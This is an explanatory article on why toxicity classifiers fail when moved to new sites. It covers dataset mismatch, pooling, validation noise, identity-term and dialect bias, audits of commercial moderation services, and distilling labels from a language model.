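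Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko ran a topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, on the classifier's Wikipedia training data and got 20 topics. One consists mostly of swearing, and the classifier caught every sexist or racist tweet that fell under it. The abuse it missed was worded differently. They blame both the narrower definitions used to label the tweets and the thin coverage of such abuse in the Wikipedia data. Their data can't separate these two explanations, because the Wikipedia annotators did not label the tweets.

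They then tested three properties of the training set.

Increasing the training sample from 10,000 to 30,000 comments did not change accuracy on any class of tweet, averaged over five balanced samples of each size.

To test the effect of class balance, they kept all the toxic comments and varied the number of harmless ones, from equal numbers up to about nine times as many. With more harmless comments, the model caught fewer offensive tweets of every kind and wrongly flagged fewer normal ones. Macro-F1 barely changed, from 0.896 at one end of the range to 0.899 at the other.

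The topics were sorted by hand into general ones (26% of the comments), ones linked to swearing or to groups that people often abuse (20%), and ones about running Wikipedia, such as edits, sources and copyright (54%). A model trained only on the last group flagged a large number of harmless tweets. It had apparently learned to treat anything not about editing an encyclopedia as toxic, whereas Gröndahl and colleagues' network treated unknown words as a sign that a comment was harmless.

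Finally they removed the Wikipedia-specific comments from the full training set. The table gives the share of tweets classified correctly:

| Test tweets | Full training set | Without Wikipedia-specific harmless comments | Without any Wikipedia-specific comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Hateful (Founta) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
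| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Normal (Founta) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Removing harmless comments changes the class balance, which on its own would have raised the figures in the first four rows and lowered those in the last. The last row rose too, so the topics seem to have mattered. I wouldn't claim more than that, because the argument depends on a one-point gain and the paper doesn't report the spread between runs for this comparison.

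The gains are also small compared with the gaps, as the model still missed 70% of the sexist tweets after the best pruning. The more useful result in practice is perhaps that removing more than half of the corpus left the score on Wikipedia unchanged at 0.89 and lowered the score on racist tweets by only three points. A team can do this before paying for labels, because the topic model does not need them.

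### Pooling datasets at a fixed size

If more comments from one source don't help, comments from many sources might. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, merged 13 datasets into 83,230 tweets labelled as hateful or not. They trained each model on the single dataset that worked best for it, on a sample of the pool with the same number of tweets, and on the whole training pool of 58,213 tweets. BERTweet and TimeLMs are relatives of BERT pretrained on tweets. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over 12 test sets:

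| Model | Tweets in the best single dataset | Best single dataset | Pool, same size | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 5,291 | 0.583 | 0.686 | 0.701 |
| BERT | 2,099 | 0.572 | 0.614 | 0.679 |
| TimeLMs | 1,147 | 0.610 | 0.640 | 0.707 |
| RoBERTa | 1,147 | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.697 |

At equal size, the pooled data beat the best single dataset by 3 to 10 points. Antypas and Camacho-Collados conclude that diversity helps regardless of dataset size.

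Much of this advantage comes from one unusual test set of tweets about prejudice against East Asian people, 97% of which are hateful. The models trained on a single dataset scored between 0.10 and 0.20 on it, presumably because they flagged very few tweets. The models trained on the sample of the pool scored 0.49 to 0.54, about what a rule that flags everything would score. Without this test set, the average gain from pooling is 7.5 points for BERTweet, 1.9 for BERT and slightly below zero for the other two.

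The comparison also changed more than diversity. Half of the tweets in each equal-sized sample were hateful, compared with 12 to 33% in the single datasets. The pooled models had also trained on a few tweets from the training data of each of the 12 datasets in the test.

With pooling, all four models scored 10 to 25 points higher on the only test that used tweets from outside the pool. But that test has only 171 tweets, 20 of them hateful, all labelled by a single annotator. The equal-sized samples also beat the whole pool on this test, which suggests that class balance accounts for some of the gain. Pooling probably helps, though by less than the averages imply.

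### Why local learning curves rise

Röttger and colleagues' Spanish model, described in the previous section, gained 34 points between 20 and 2,000 examples, while BERT gained nothing between 10,000 and 30,000 Wikipedia comments. These results are compatible. The Spanish training tweets came from the same dataset as the test tweets, so adding more of them reduced the sampling error without introducing a mismatch. With 10,000 comments, most of BERT's sampling error had presumably gone, and the mismatch, which does not depend on the number of comments, kept the model from catching sexist tweets.

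The results on pooled tweets are consistent with this. TimeLMs and RoBERTa gained about 7 points when the pool grew from 1,146 tweets to 58,213, while BERTweet, which started from 5,290, gained 1.5. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the benefit of size seems to come in the first few thousand examples. Yuan and Rizoiu also found diminishing gains when they trained one model on several hate speech datasets at once. For most target datasets, each added dataset helped less after about the fifth.

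Outside data can also substitute for local data when local data is scarce. Röttger and colleagues trained a multilingual model on 20,000 English examples before adding Italian tweets. With 20 Italian tweets it scored 0.66, against 0.40 for an Italian model with no English training. With 200 tweets both scored 0.73, and with 2,000 the Italian model led by 0.79 to 0.76. Goldzycher and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found that the locally trained model had mostly caught up by 2,000 examples. We would expect this from the second theorem, but we can't use the theorem to work out how many local examples a given site needs before the locally trained model catches up.

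### Four tests

A site can use four tests to tell whether its problem is mismatch or lack of data. All four need the same local test set, with at least a few hundred toxic comments, and a threshold-independent metric such as ROC AUC, so that a badly placed threshold is not mistaken for a mismatch.

1. **Draw a learning curve on local comments.** Train the same model on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and so on, with several random seeds and the same number of training steps at each size. If the curve is still rising at the end, the site lacks local data.
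2. **Train a size-matched outside model.** Use the same model, the same number of comments and the same share of toxic ones, but take them from the public corpus. The quantity of data can't explain a gap between the two. Then give the outside model ten times as much, to see whether quantity was holding it back.
3. **Train a classifier to tell source comments from target comments.** This takes no toxicity labels. If the classifier is wrong on a share *e* of new comments, half of them from each side, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2*e*), which is 0 for a coin toss and 2 for perfect separation. The words it relies on reveal what differs.
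4. **Relabel a sample of source comments under the local definition.** Then score the outside model against both sets of labels. The comments are the same, so any difference comes from the labelling.

The second test requires both models to be trained in the same way. Two entries in a 2026 contest on chat from the game *World of Tanks* reached opposite conclusions about whether Jigsaw's comments help. Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026), in *thaulab@EEUCA 2026*, got a macro-F1 of 0.54 from plain BERT and 0.32 from a Detoxify model, which had already been trained on Jigsaw's comments. They concluded that general toxicity training hurts performance on game chat. But they adjusted all 110 million of BERT's parameters and only about 200,000 of Detoxify's, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the earlier training. Karki, Kafle and Ghimire (2026), in *ShriNep@EEUCA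 2026*, added 16,225 toxic Jigsaw comments to the game data, changed nothing else, and raised their score from 0.525 to 0.551.

The third test takes little work, and Ben-David and colleagues found that its estimate tracked how much accuracy their review classifiers lost when moved from one product category to another. On its own it gives little evidence about toxicity, because a classifier can separate two sites perfectly by comment length or link formatting.

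People are most likely to skip the fourth test, because it uses labels without adding to the local training set. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that a changed labelling rule is the main cause of lost performance in a wide range of cases. That evidence concerns machine learning in general and may not hold for comments, but it is a reason to check.

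*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes a way to split the drop in performance without relabelling any comments. The method compares the model's errors under the source and target labels on the kinds of comment that occur at both sites, and attributes the difference to labelling. It attributes the rest of the drop to the change in comments, first from the source to the shared kinds and then from the shared kinds to the target. It cannot show whether labelling differs on comments that only one site has, and for a specialised community those may be the ones that matter.

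### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the chess site from earlier has labelled 6,000 of its own comments, 600 of them toxic. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) It found that many by adding comments that users had reported. It keeps 2,000 for testing, 200 of them toxic, and compares its own data with the Wikipedia corpus by ROC AUC on those test comments:

| Training comments | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
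|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the chess site | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 | – |
| From Wikipedia | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With 200 toxic test comments, each score is uncertain by 3 or 4 points either way.

The model trained on 500 chess comments scores about the same as the one trained on 40,000 Wikipedia comments, but for different reasons. The chess model lacks data, and its score rises 11 points when it is trained on 4,000 comments. The Wikipedia model is limited by mismatch, and its score rose only one point when its training set grew from 4,000 to 40,000 comments. When each is trained on 4,000 comments, the chess model scores 14 points higher, and that gap measures the mismatch.

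The site then trains a classifier to separate its own comments from Wikipedia's, which misclassifies 8% of new ones. The estimated divergence is 2(1 − 0.16) = 1.68, and half of that is 0.84, so the bound allows almost any error and doesn't help. But the words that best separate the two sets are "article" and "edit" for Wikipedia and "rook" and "blunder" for the site. The site drops Wikipedia's harmless comments about editing and retrains the toxicity model, and the score rises from 0.75 to 0.78.

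For the last test, three moderators relabel 2,000 held-out Wikipedia comments by the chess site's rules. The Wikipedia model scores 0.95 against the original labels, 0.90 against the moderators' labels, and 0.75 on the chess comments. Of the 20 points it loses, about 5 appear when the definition changes and 15 when the comments change. Some of the 5 may be noise, because labels from three moderators are less stable than labels from Wikipedia's ten annotators. Having a second group of three relabel the same comments could show how much. The split also depends on which comments are relabelled. Hardly anybody on Wikipedia uses the word "patzer", so if the two sites would label it differently, that disagreement is counted in the 15 points.

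So the site should stop adding Wikipedia comments and use its own. It is less clear whether it should label another 4,000, because the last doubling of its labelled data added two points, a gain too small for a test set of this size to confirm.

### When the validation set misleads

A team usually compares models on its validation set, and a small one can make noise look like a mismatch. The *World of Tanks* contest provides an example. Its 35 teams had to sort chat messages into six classes, from harmless to threats and extremism, and the organisers ranked them by macro-F1. Pulipaka (2026), in *PSK@EEUCA 2026*, came fourth and reports a "validation trap", in which models with high validation scores did badly on the test set:

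| System | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Two steps: toxic or not, then which kind | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Trained first on chat from DOTA 2 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| The same with 5% synthetic messages | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Pulipaka suspects the annotators labelled the two sets differently, which would be concept shift inside a single corpus. The models that did well on the test predicted the rarer kinds of abuse more often.

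A simpler explanation is that the rarest classes have too few messages to give stable scores. The six classes' shares of the training and test sets differ by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, as expected from an ordinary random split. But the 5,375 test messages include only eight threats and three extremist messages, and each of these classes counts for a sixth of the macro-F1. The final system found all three extremist messages and raised one false alarm. Missing one of them would have lowered its macro-F1 by 3 points, more than the 2.6 points Karki and colleagues gained from Jigsaw's comments, and missing all three would have lowered it by 14 points. The validation set is about the same size, so the best scores on it are partly luck.

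The results of the experiments with synthetic data also look like noise. Pulipaka had a language model paraphrase messages from the rare classes, added them in seven proportions from 0 to 15%, and concluded that 5% is a narrow optimum. The test score was 0.62 at 5%, 0.46 at 7% and 0.59 at 10%. I can't think of a reason why two percentage points more synthetic data should lower the score by 16 points and another three should reverse most of the drop. Validation and test scores are practically uncorrelated across the seven versions (about −0.03), so the validation set was useless for choosing the proportion. Selecting by validation score would have led to the version without synthetic data.

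Inconsistent labels limit the score on any split of this corpus, but they don't explain the gap between validation and test scores, because they should lower both about equally. Guragain and colleagues found that 17% of the training messages have a text that also occurs with a different label. For instance, "wtf" is labelled offensive in 77% of its 208 appearances and harmless in most of the others, depending on what was happening in the match.

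A team whose model scores differently on its validation and test messages can mix the two sets, split them at random a few hundred times, and score the same predictions on both halves each time. If gaps as large as the original one are common, chance is enough to explain it. If they almost never appear, either the two sets really differ or the team has tuned its model too closely to the validation set. A fresh sample of labelled messages would show which.

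## Whose comments does a mismatched model misjudge?

When a toxicity model is used on a new site, its error rate rises more on comments that mention a frequently attacked group and on comments in a dialect that appears in its training corpus mostly in abusive examples. The model can flag a harmless post that says "I'm gay" and miss a politely worded attack on gay people. These gaps exist within a single language, in addition to the gaps between languages and countries that HateDay measured.

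### How a word becomes a warning sign

Suppose a training corpus has 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them toxic. The word "Muslim" occurs in 50 comments, and 30 of those are toxic, because people on that site mostly bring up Muslims to insult them. (These numbers are invented.)

A naive Bayes classifier starts with the odds that any comment is toxic, here 1 to 9. For each word in the comment, it multiplies the odds by the word's frequency in toxic comments divided by its frequency in harmless ones. For "Muslim" this factor is (30/1,000) ÷ (20/9,000) = 13.5, so the odds become 13.5 to 9, a probability of 0.60. If every other word in "The Muslim families are bringing dessert" is equally common in toxic and harmless comments, the sentence scores 0.60, and the classifier flags it at a threshold of 0.5. If "Dutch" replaces "Muslim" and is also equally common in both, the sentence scores 0.10.

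An in-domain test would barely show the problem. Only 20 of the 9,000 harmless comments contain "Muslim", so getting all of them wrong adds 0.2 percentage points to the false-positive rate. An interfaith forum might have 10,000 comments, 200 of them toxic. If 2,000 comments there contain "Muslim" and 40 of those are toxic, the word doesn't predict toxicity, because the rate is 2% with or without it. Unless other words change its decisions, the classifier flags all 1,960 harmless comments that contain "Muslim", a false-positive rate of 20%. This is covariate shift, as with the football tweets in Waseem and Hovy's corpus.

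A neural network can in principle learn that context matters, but 20 harmless examples provide little evidence of this. Adding 250 harmless comments containing the word would lower its toxic share to 30 in 300, or 10%, the same as in the whole corpus. The dessert sentence would then score 0.10.

### Identity terms in the Wikipedia corpus

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this pattern in Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments and tried the same remedy. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments were toxic, so about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic. By the same calculation, the share was 38% for "homosexual" and 11%, barely above the overall rate, for "black". An early Perspective model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82,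 according to slides published by Data Council, a conference organiser.

Google reports that the raters' labels were correct and that most training comments containing identity terms were toxic. Of the 13 terms for which Dixon and colleagues give frequencies, only "gay" appears mostly in toxic comments. But Google's point about labels still means that a team could check every label, find no errors, and train a model with this bias.

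Dixon and colleagues started from 127,820 comments and a list of 51 identity terms. For the terms with the most skewed counts, they added sentences from Wikipedia articles, 4,620 in all, until the toxic share of the examples containing each term matched that of the rest of the corpus. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, since toxic comments tend to be short. They didn't need to label the added sentences because encyclopedia articles are rarely abusive. In a check of 1,000, 99.5% were harmless. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random additions from Wikipedia. They trained each version ten times and tested it on ordinary comments and on 77,000 template sentences such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", half of them toxic.

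ROC AUC on ordinary comments stayed at 0.96. Dixon and colleagues measured the bias by adding up the absolute differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. The remedy lowered this sum from 74.1 to 52.9, while the random additions raised it to 77.7. With about 50 terms, the sum can't exceed about 50, so these figures are presumably totals over the ten runs. If so, a typical term's false-positive rate was about 15 percentage points from the overall rate before the remedy and about 11 points after it, so most of the gap remained.

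### Three scores for one group

A false-positive rate depends on the threshold. Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed three versions of ROC AUC that compare a subgroup, the comments mentioning some identity, with the background, which is all the others. Take these invented scores:

| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 0.30, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.95 |
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 |

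- **Subgroup AUC** uses only the subgroup's comments. Every toxic one scores higher than every harmless one, so it is 9/9, or 1.0.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless subgroup comments. The toxic comment wins in 6 of 9 pairs, so it is 0.67. A low value predicts false alarms about the subgroup.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic subgroup comments. The toxic one always wins, so it is 1.0. A low value predicts missed abuse.

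The model scores every toxic comment above every harmless one within the subgroup and within the background, and its overall AUC is 0.92. Yet no single threshold works well for both groups. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three harmless subgroup comments, while a threshold of 0.78 flags none of them but misses two of the three toxic background comments.

Borkan and colleagues scored the template sentences with the first version of Perspective and with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with added harmless examples. In the first version, BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, which is worse than chance. Harmless sentences with the word scored higher than toxic sentences about other groups more often than not. In the sixth version, the AUC was 0.91. "Gay" rose from 0.57 to 0.84 and "lesbian" from 0.67 to 0.98.

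### Tweets in African American English

Dialect, like an identity term, can lead a model to score a harmless comment as toxic. African American English (AAE) is a dialect common among, but not limited to, African Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives two sentences that AAE speakers would consider equally harmless. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%.

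They trained one neural classifier on Davidson's tweets and another on Founta's, then compared their errors on held-out tweets in African American English (AAE) and in what they call white-aligned English. They sorted the tweets by dialect with a statistical model by Blodgett and colleagues, which had learned word patterns from geolocated tweets and census data.

| Training corpus | Error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
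|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Wrongly labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Wrongly labelled harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Wrongly labelled abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Wrongly labelled normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Each figure is a share of the tweets that truly belong to another class. The classifiers erred towards flagging AAE tweets and towards clearing white-aligned ones. Overall accuracy on Davidson's tweets was still higher for AAE tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5% for white-aligned ones. Most AAE tweets in that corpus are labelled "offensive", so a classifier that nearly always predicts "offensive" for them is usually right. A site that compared only accuracy would conclude that the model favoured AAE speakers.

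Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple word-based classifiers on five Twitter corpora, including one Davidson had helped build two years earlier. They ran the classifiers on tweets by users whose language the Blodgett model rated as strongly black-aligned or white-aligned. The classifier trained on Davidson's corpus labelled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets offensive and 4.9% hate speech, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of white-aligned tweets. The one trained on Founta's corpus labelled 17.8% of black-aligned tweets abusive and 11.1% hateful, compared with 8.0% and 6.1% of white-aligned tweets. Of eleven comparisons, only one showed a significantly higher rate for white-aligned tweets, and it concerned a class that the classifier almost never predicted.

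These are flagging rates, not error rates, because nobody had labelled the tweets. They show bias only if the two groups of tweets contain similar amounts of abuse. Sap and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption when they apply their classifiers to unlabelled tweets.

### Annotators, sampling or the dialect estimator

There are three rival explanations for the dialect gap, and each has some evidence behind it.

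Annotators may misread the dialect. Sap and colleagues tested this by having crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions. When workers saw only the text, they judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. That share fell to 33.1% when they also saw the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. So part of the label depends on what annotators know about the writer. Some workers may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of them were white. Sap and colleagues did not retrain a classifier on the new labels, so it is unclear how much of the 46.3% would go away.

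Replacing crowd workers with better annotators may not be enough to fix the problem. In the 2019 study by Davidson and colleagues, feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the five corpora, and a classifier trained on it still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones. But the tweets in that corpus were collected by keyword search, so the disparity could come from the annotators, the sampling or both.

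Sampling by keyword can over-represent communities that use the listed words casually, as Davidson's corpus over-represents AAE. In the comparison tweets, the n-word spelled with a final "-a" occurred in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" occurred in 1.7% and 0.5%. The classifiers trained on Davidson's and Founta's corpora put nearly every tweet containing either word into one of the two abusive classes, regardless of dialect.

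The share of tweets containing at least one of the two words is at most 3.3 percentage points higher among the black-aligned tweets. The total gap in flagging rates is about 14 points for the classifier trained on Davidson's corpus and 15 for the one trained on Founta's, so the two words explain less than a quarter of it. The rest must come from other vocabulary, harmless features of the dialect, or real differences in how much abuse the two sets of tweets contain.

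The dialect estimator could inflate the gap. It identifies black-aligned language partly by word frequencies, and some of those words also make toxicity classifiers more likely to flag a tweet. The same swear word may therefore cause a tweet to be both counted as AAE and flagged. Sap and colleagues checked this with 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on Davidson's corpus labelled 20.0% of the tweets by African American users offensive and 13.5% of those by white users, a ratio of 1.5. With the estimator, the shares were 38.7% and 18.5%, a ratio of 2.1.

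A gap remains without the estimator. That drop does not show that the estimator is wrong, because many African Americans tweet mostly in standard English, and the classifier has no basis for treating those tweets differently. Of the three explanations, sampling and annotation both seem to contribute to the gap, while the estimator seems to affect its size more than its existence. None of these studies varied sampling and annotation separately on the same tweets, so how much each contributes is unknown.

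### The worst group in Civil Comments

*WILDS* (2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets for testing how well models perform under distribution shifts. One dataset consists of the Civil Comments with identity labels. It groups comments by which of eight identities they mention (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, black and white) and whether they are toxic or harmless. A model's main score is its accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

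DistilBERT, a small BERT variant, averaged 92.2% accuracy after ordinary training, but only 56.0% on its worst group. The average can stay high because the groups are small. If a group makes up 1% of the comments, a fall in its accuracy from 92% to 56% lowers the average by less than 0.4 points. Worst-group accuracy also varied far more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, compared with 0.1 for the average.

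Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all comments, so a small group has little influence. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives extra weight to whichever group currently has the highest penalty. It raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0% but lowered average accuracy to 89.9%. Two other methods, CORAL and IRM, reached a worst-group accuracy of about 66%, but the WILDS team attributes their gains to their code also showing the model more examples from the small groups.

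Later work has narrowed the gap further. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports that a method called Fish reached a worst-group accuracy 4% above the best WILDS baseline, with about the same average accuracy as ordinary training. When Lees and colleagues fine-tuned Jigsaw's newer Perspective model on Civil Comments, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was a third to a half smaller than Group DRO's 19.9 points, which would be roughly 10 to 13 points.

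Progress since then is hard to judge, partly because researchers use different groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, merges all identities into one and uses only four groups, based on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. A model that fails on comments about Muslims but does well on comments about men could still score well on that test.

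To save computing time, developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. *Lost in Distillation* (Chvasta, Lees and colleagues, 2022) warns that the small model can lose robustness on identity-related comments without this showing in its headline scores.

### Audits of moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) still found the pattern in five commercial services audited between March and August 2024. The audit used about five million queries drawn from four datasets, balanced so that each group had as many hateful as harmless texts. The table gives the group scores on Civil Comments as pinned AUC, an older metric calculated on an equal mix of a group's comments and comments from the whole dataset. The best possible score is 1.0.

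| Service | Black | LGBTQIA+ | Female | Latinx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Perspective | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Google Natural Language | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Microsoft Azure | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Even the two best services were about 10 points worse on comments about black and LGBTQIA+ people than on comments about women or Latinx people. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

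A dataset's labels could cause such gaps, so Hartmann and colleagues also swapped identity words in otherwise identical sentences. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than those with its majority counterpart. The effect was small for words referring to women or black people, and words for Latinx people often scored lower than "white". Scores from OpenAI's service changed least. This test doesn't depend on the dataset's labels, but the sentences were mostly short and simple.

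The auditors then read a sample of 928 false alarms on two of the datasets. Harmless sentences that merely named a group made up 15 to 27% of the false alarms for four of the services, and 6% for Perspective. The services also flagged counter-speech, in which people quote or answer hate to oppose it. The auditors judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms to be hateful, so some of the error was in the datasets.

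All five services also missed a lot of hate that contains no slurs. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful ToxiGen statements but wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its ROC AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate.

Language models used as moderators have a similar weakness with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation models, four general-purpose models and Perspective on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. The posts come from a corpus described in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), in which at least five members of the relevant community labelled each post. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed use.

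Chance and Chang measured the models' agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. On the n-word, the best model scored 0.04 and nearly all the others scored below zero. WildGuard, a guard model meant for chatbot prompts, flagged every reclaimed post.

Some of this failure comes from the task itself, because the annotators had to assume the author belonged to the group, which a moderation service often can't tell from the text alone. The sample is also small, and the language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the audit is weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

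Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. This helped four models and hurt two, Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma's F1 for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after they told it that reclaimed language breaks no rule. Its violation scores fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, which increased the risk of missing real abuse. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) also reports that current language-model moderators generalise poorly to under-represented categories.

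### Does debiasing survive a move?

The evidence that adding training examples reduces bias is mixed, and it is stronger for specific words than for groups. Jigsaw's added examples came from Wikipedia, and Borkan and colleagues tested the resulting Perspective model on Civil Comments, a different site. On comments under 100 characters, where the original bias was largest, scores improved for most identity groups. Over comments of all lengths, they hardly changed. For groups for which Jigsaw had added no examples, such as black and Asian people, scores did not improve even on short comments. The 2024 audit is consistent with these results. Perspective made the fewest errors on plain mentions of a group, but "gay" was still among the five words that contributed most to its false alarms on HateXplain. Jigsaw had changed much else in the model by then, so the added examples may not be why it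 did well on plain mentions.

Rebalancing a corpus can also narrow the gap between groups by one measure and widen it by another. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, found that 14.9% of the Civil Comments mentioning an identity were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. They built a training set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, both with and without identities. Training on it raised their logistic regression model's false-positive rate from 3% to 10% on identity comments and from 1% to 6% on the rest. The ratio between the two rates fell from 3 to under 2, but the difference grew from 2 to 4 percentage points. Half of the new training set was toxic, compared with 8% of the original, so the model learned to predict toxicity far too often.

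Methods that aim to protect the group a model does worst on need examples of that group in training. Civil Comments in WILDS is an easy case because its training and test comments come from the same platform and mention the same identities. Group DRO, one such method, scored below ordinary training on all nine other WILDS datasets, most of which test a model on new places or sources, such as another hospital. Those datasets are mostly images, so the result may not apply to comments, but it gives no reason to expect a gain on the source corpus to carry over to a new one.

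Some training methods could make these errors worse. Training on *counterfactually augmented data*, texts that people have edited slightly to reverse the label, can teach a model to pay more attention to identity terms. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) warns that this raises the risk of flagging harmless uses of those terms, including posts by people reporting the hate they have faced.

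No single balance suits every site. In the invented example, the added comments make "Muslim" a neutral word, which is right for the interfaith forum. On a site where 60% of the comments with the word are attacks, the same correction discards useful evidence, and the model will miss some veiled attacks. Each site therefore has to check the errors on its own comments. False alarms are easier to check than missed attacks. About 250 harmless comments that mention a group are enough to measure a false-positive rate of 20% to within 5 points, and a keyword search will find them. Measuring recall just as precisely takes about 320 toxic comments for each group.

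## What helps when only a few local labels can be afforded?

Suppose a site has 5,000 unlabelled comments, a public corpus that fits them badly, and money for a few hundred human labels. Pruning the corpus by topic or pooling it with others costs little but usually gains only a few points. In recent tests, having a large language model label the site's kind of comments and training a small classifier on those labels gained much more. On three hate speech datasets, a classifier built this way with 200 human labels did slightly better than one trained on 1,000 human labels alone. The approach has failed in some cases, for instance when the language model was too weak or when the comments people labelled differed from the ones the classifier had to judge.

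### Self-training and distillation

Shubeli and colleagues transferred BERT between three datasets: Davidson's tweets, HatEval and HateXplain. Its mean ROC AUC over the six transfers was 0.672. For each transfer, they trained it on 2,000 to 7,334 labelled source posts, adapted it with 2,671 to 5,000 unlabelled target posts, and tested it on other target posts.

Self-training tries to use the pool without outside help:

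1. BERT scores every post in the pool.
2. The procedure keeps the posts where BERT gives either class a probability of at least 0.85, and treats BERT's answer as the label. This is a pseudo-label.
3. The source-trained BERT then trains on these posts, scores the pool again, and the cycle repeats up to six times.

This lowered the classifier's mean ROC AUC to 0.647. In the transfer from HateXplain to HatEval, the AUC fell from 0.655 to 0.573. Results did not change in the two transfers from HatEval, because BERT's confidence never reached 85% on any post in the pool.

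The likely reason is that BERT's pseudo-labels contain no information that BERT didn't already have. If a model trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets gives a harmless tweet about football a 0.9 chance of being sexist, self-training turns that mistake into a training example. Another experiment supports this explanation. When Shubeli and colleagues kept only the posts that BERT and a language model scored alike, the mean rose to 0.778, even though the labels were still BERT's.

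Distillation takes the labels from a stronger model, the teacher. Here it was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

1. Llama answers ten differently worded questions about each post with 0 or 1. Each prompt contains the same two labelled examples, neither of them from the target dataset.
2. The researchers read off the probability Llama gives to "1" each time and average the ten values.
3. They keep the posts where this average is at least 0.85 or at most 0.15, and use the more probable answer as the label.
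4. The source-trained BERT trains on these posts once.

Distillation raised BERT's mean ROC AUC to 0.861, close to the 0.874 that Llama reached when applied directly to the test posts. On Davidson's tweets, BERT scored higher than Llama, 0.97 to 0.95. Of four older methods that used neither Llama nor target labels, pooling the other two datasets did best, at 0.731. Continuing BERT's pretraining on the unlabelled target posts gave 0.711. On average, distillation gives no better ROC AUC than running Llama on every comment, but BERT is far cheaper to run.

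### What human labels add

To combine the two kinds of label, Shubeli and colleagues bought human labels in batches of 200. (In practice they revealed the labels that the datasets already had.) A human label replaced Llama's wherever a post had both, and after each batch BERT started again from its source-trained state and learned from everything collected so far. The table gives the mean ROC AUC over the six transfers:

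| Human labels | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.672 | 0.765 | 0.852 | 0.891 |
| Llama's labels, plus human labels for random posts | 0.861 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| Llama's labels, plus human labels where Llama was least sure | 0.861 | 0.869 | 0.891 | 0.905 |
| Best combination for each transfer | – | 0.869 | 0.894 | 0.914 |

Adding Llama's labels raises the score by 10 points when there are 200 human labels, but by less than one point when there are 2,000. The last row overstates performance because the researchers picked the best combination for each transfer after seeing the test scores. The best single rule for choosing posts reached 0.906.

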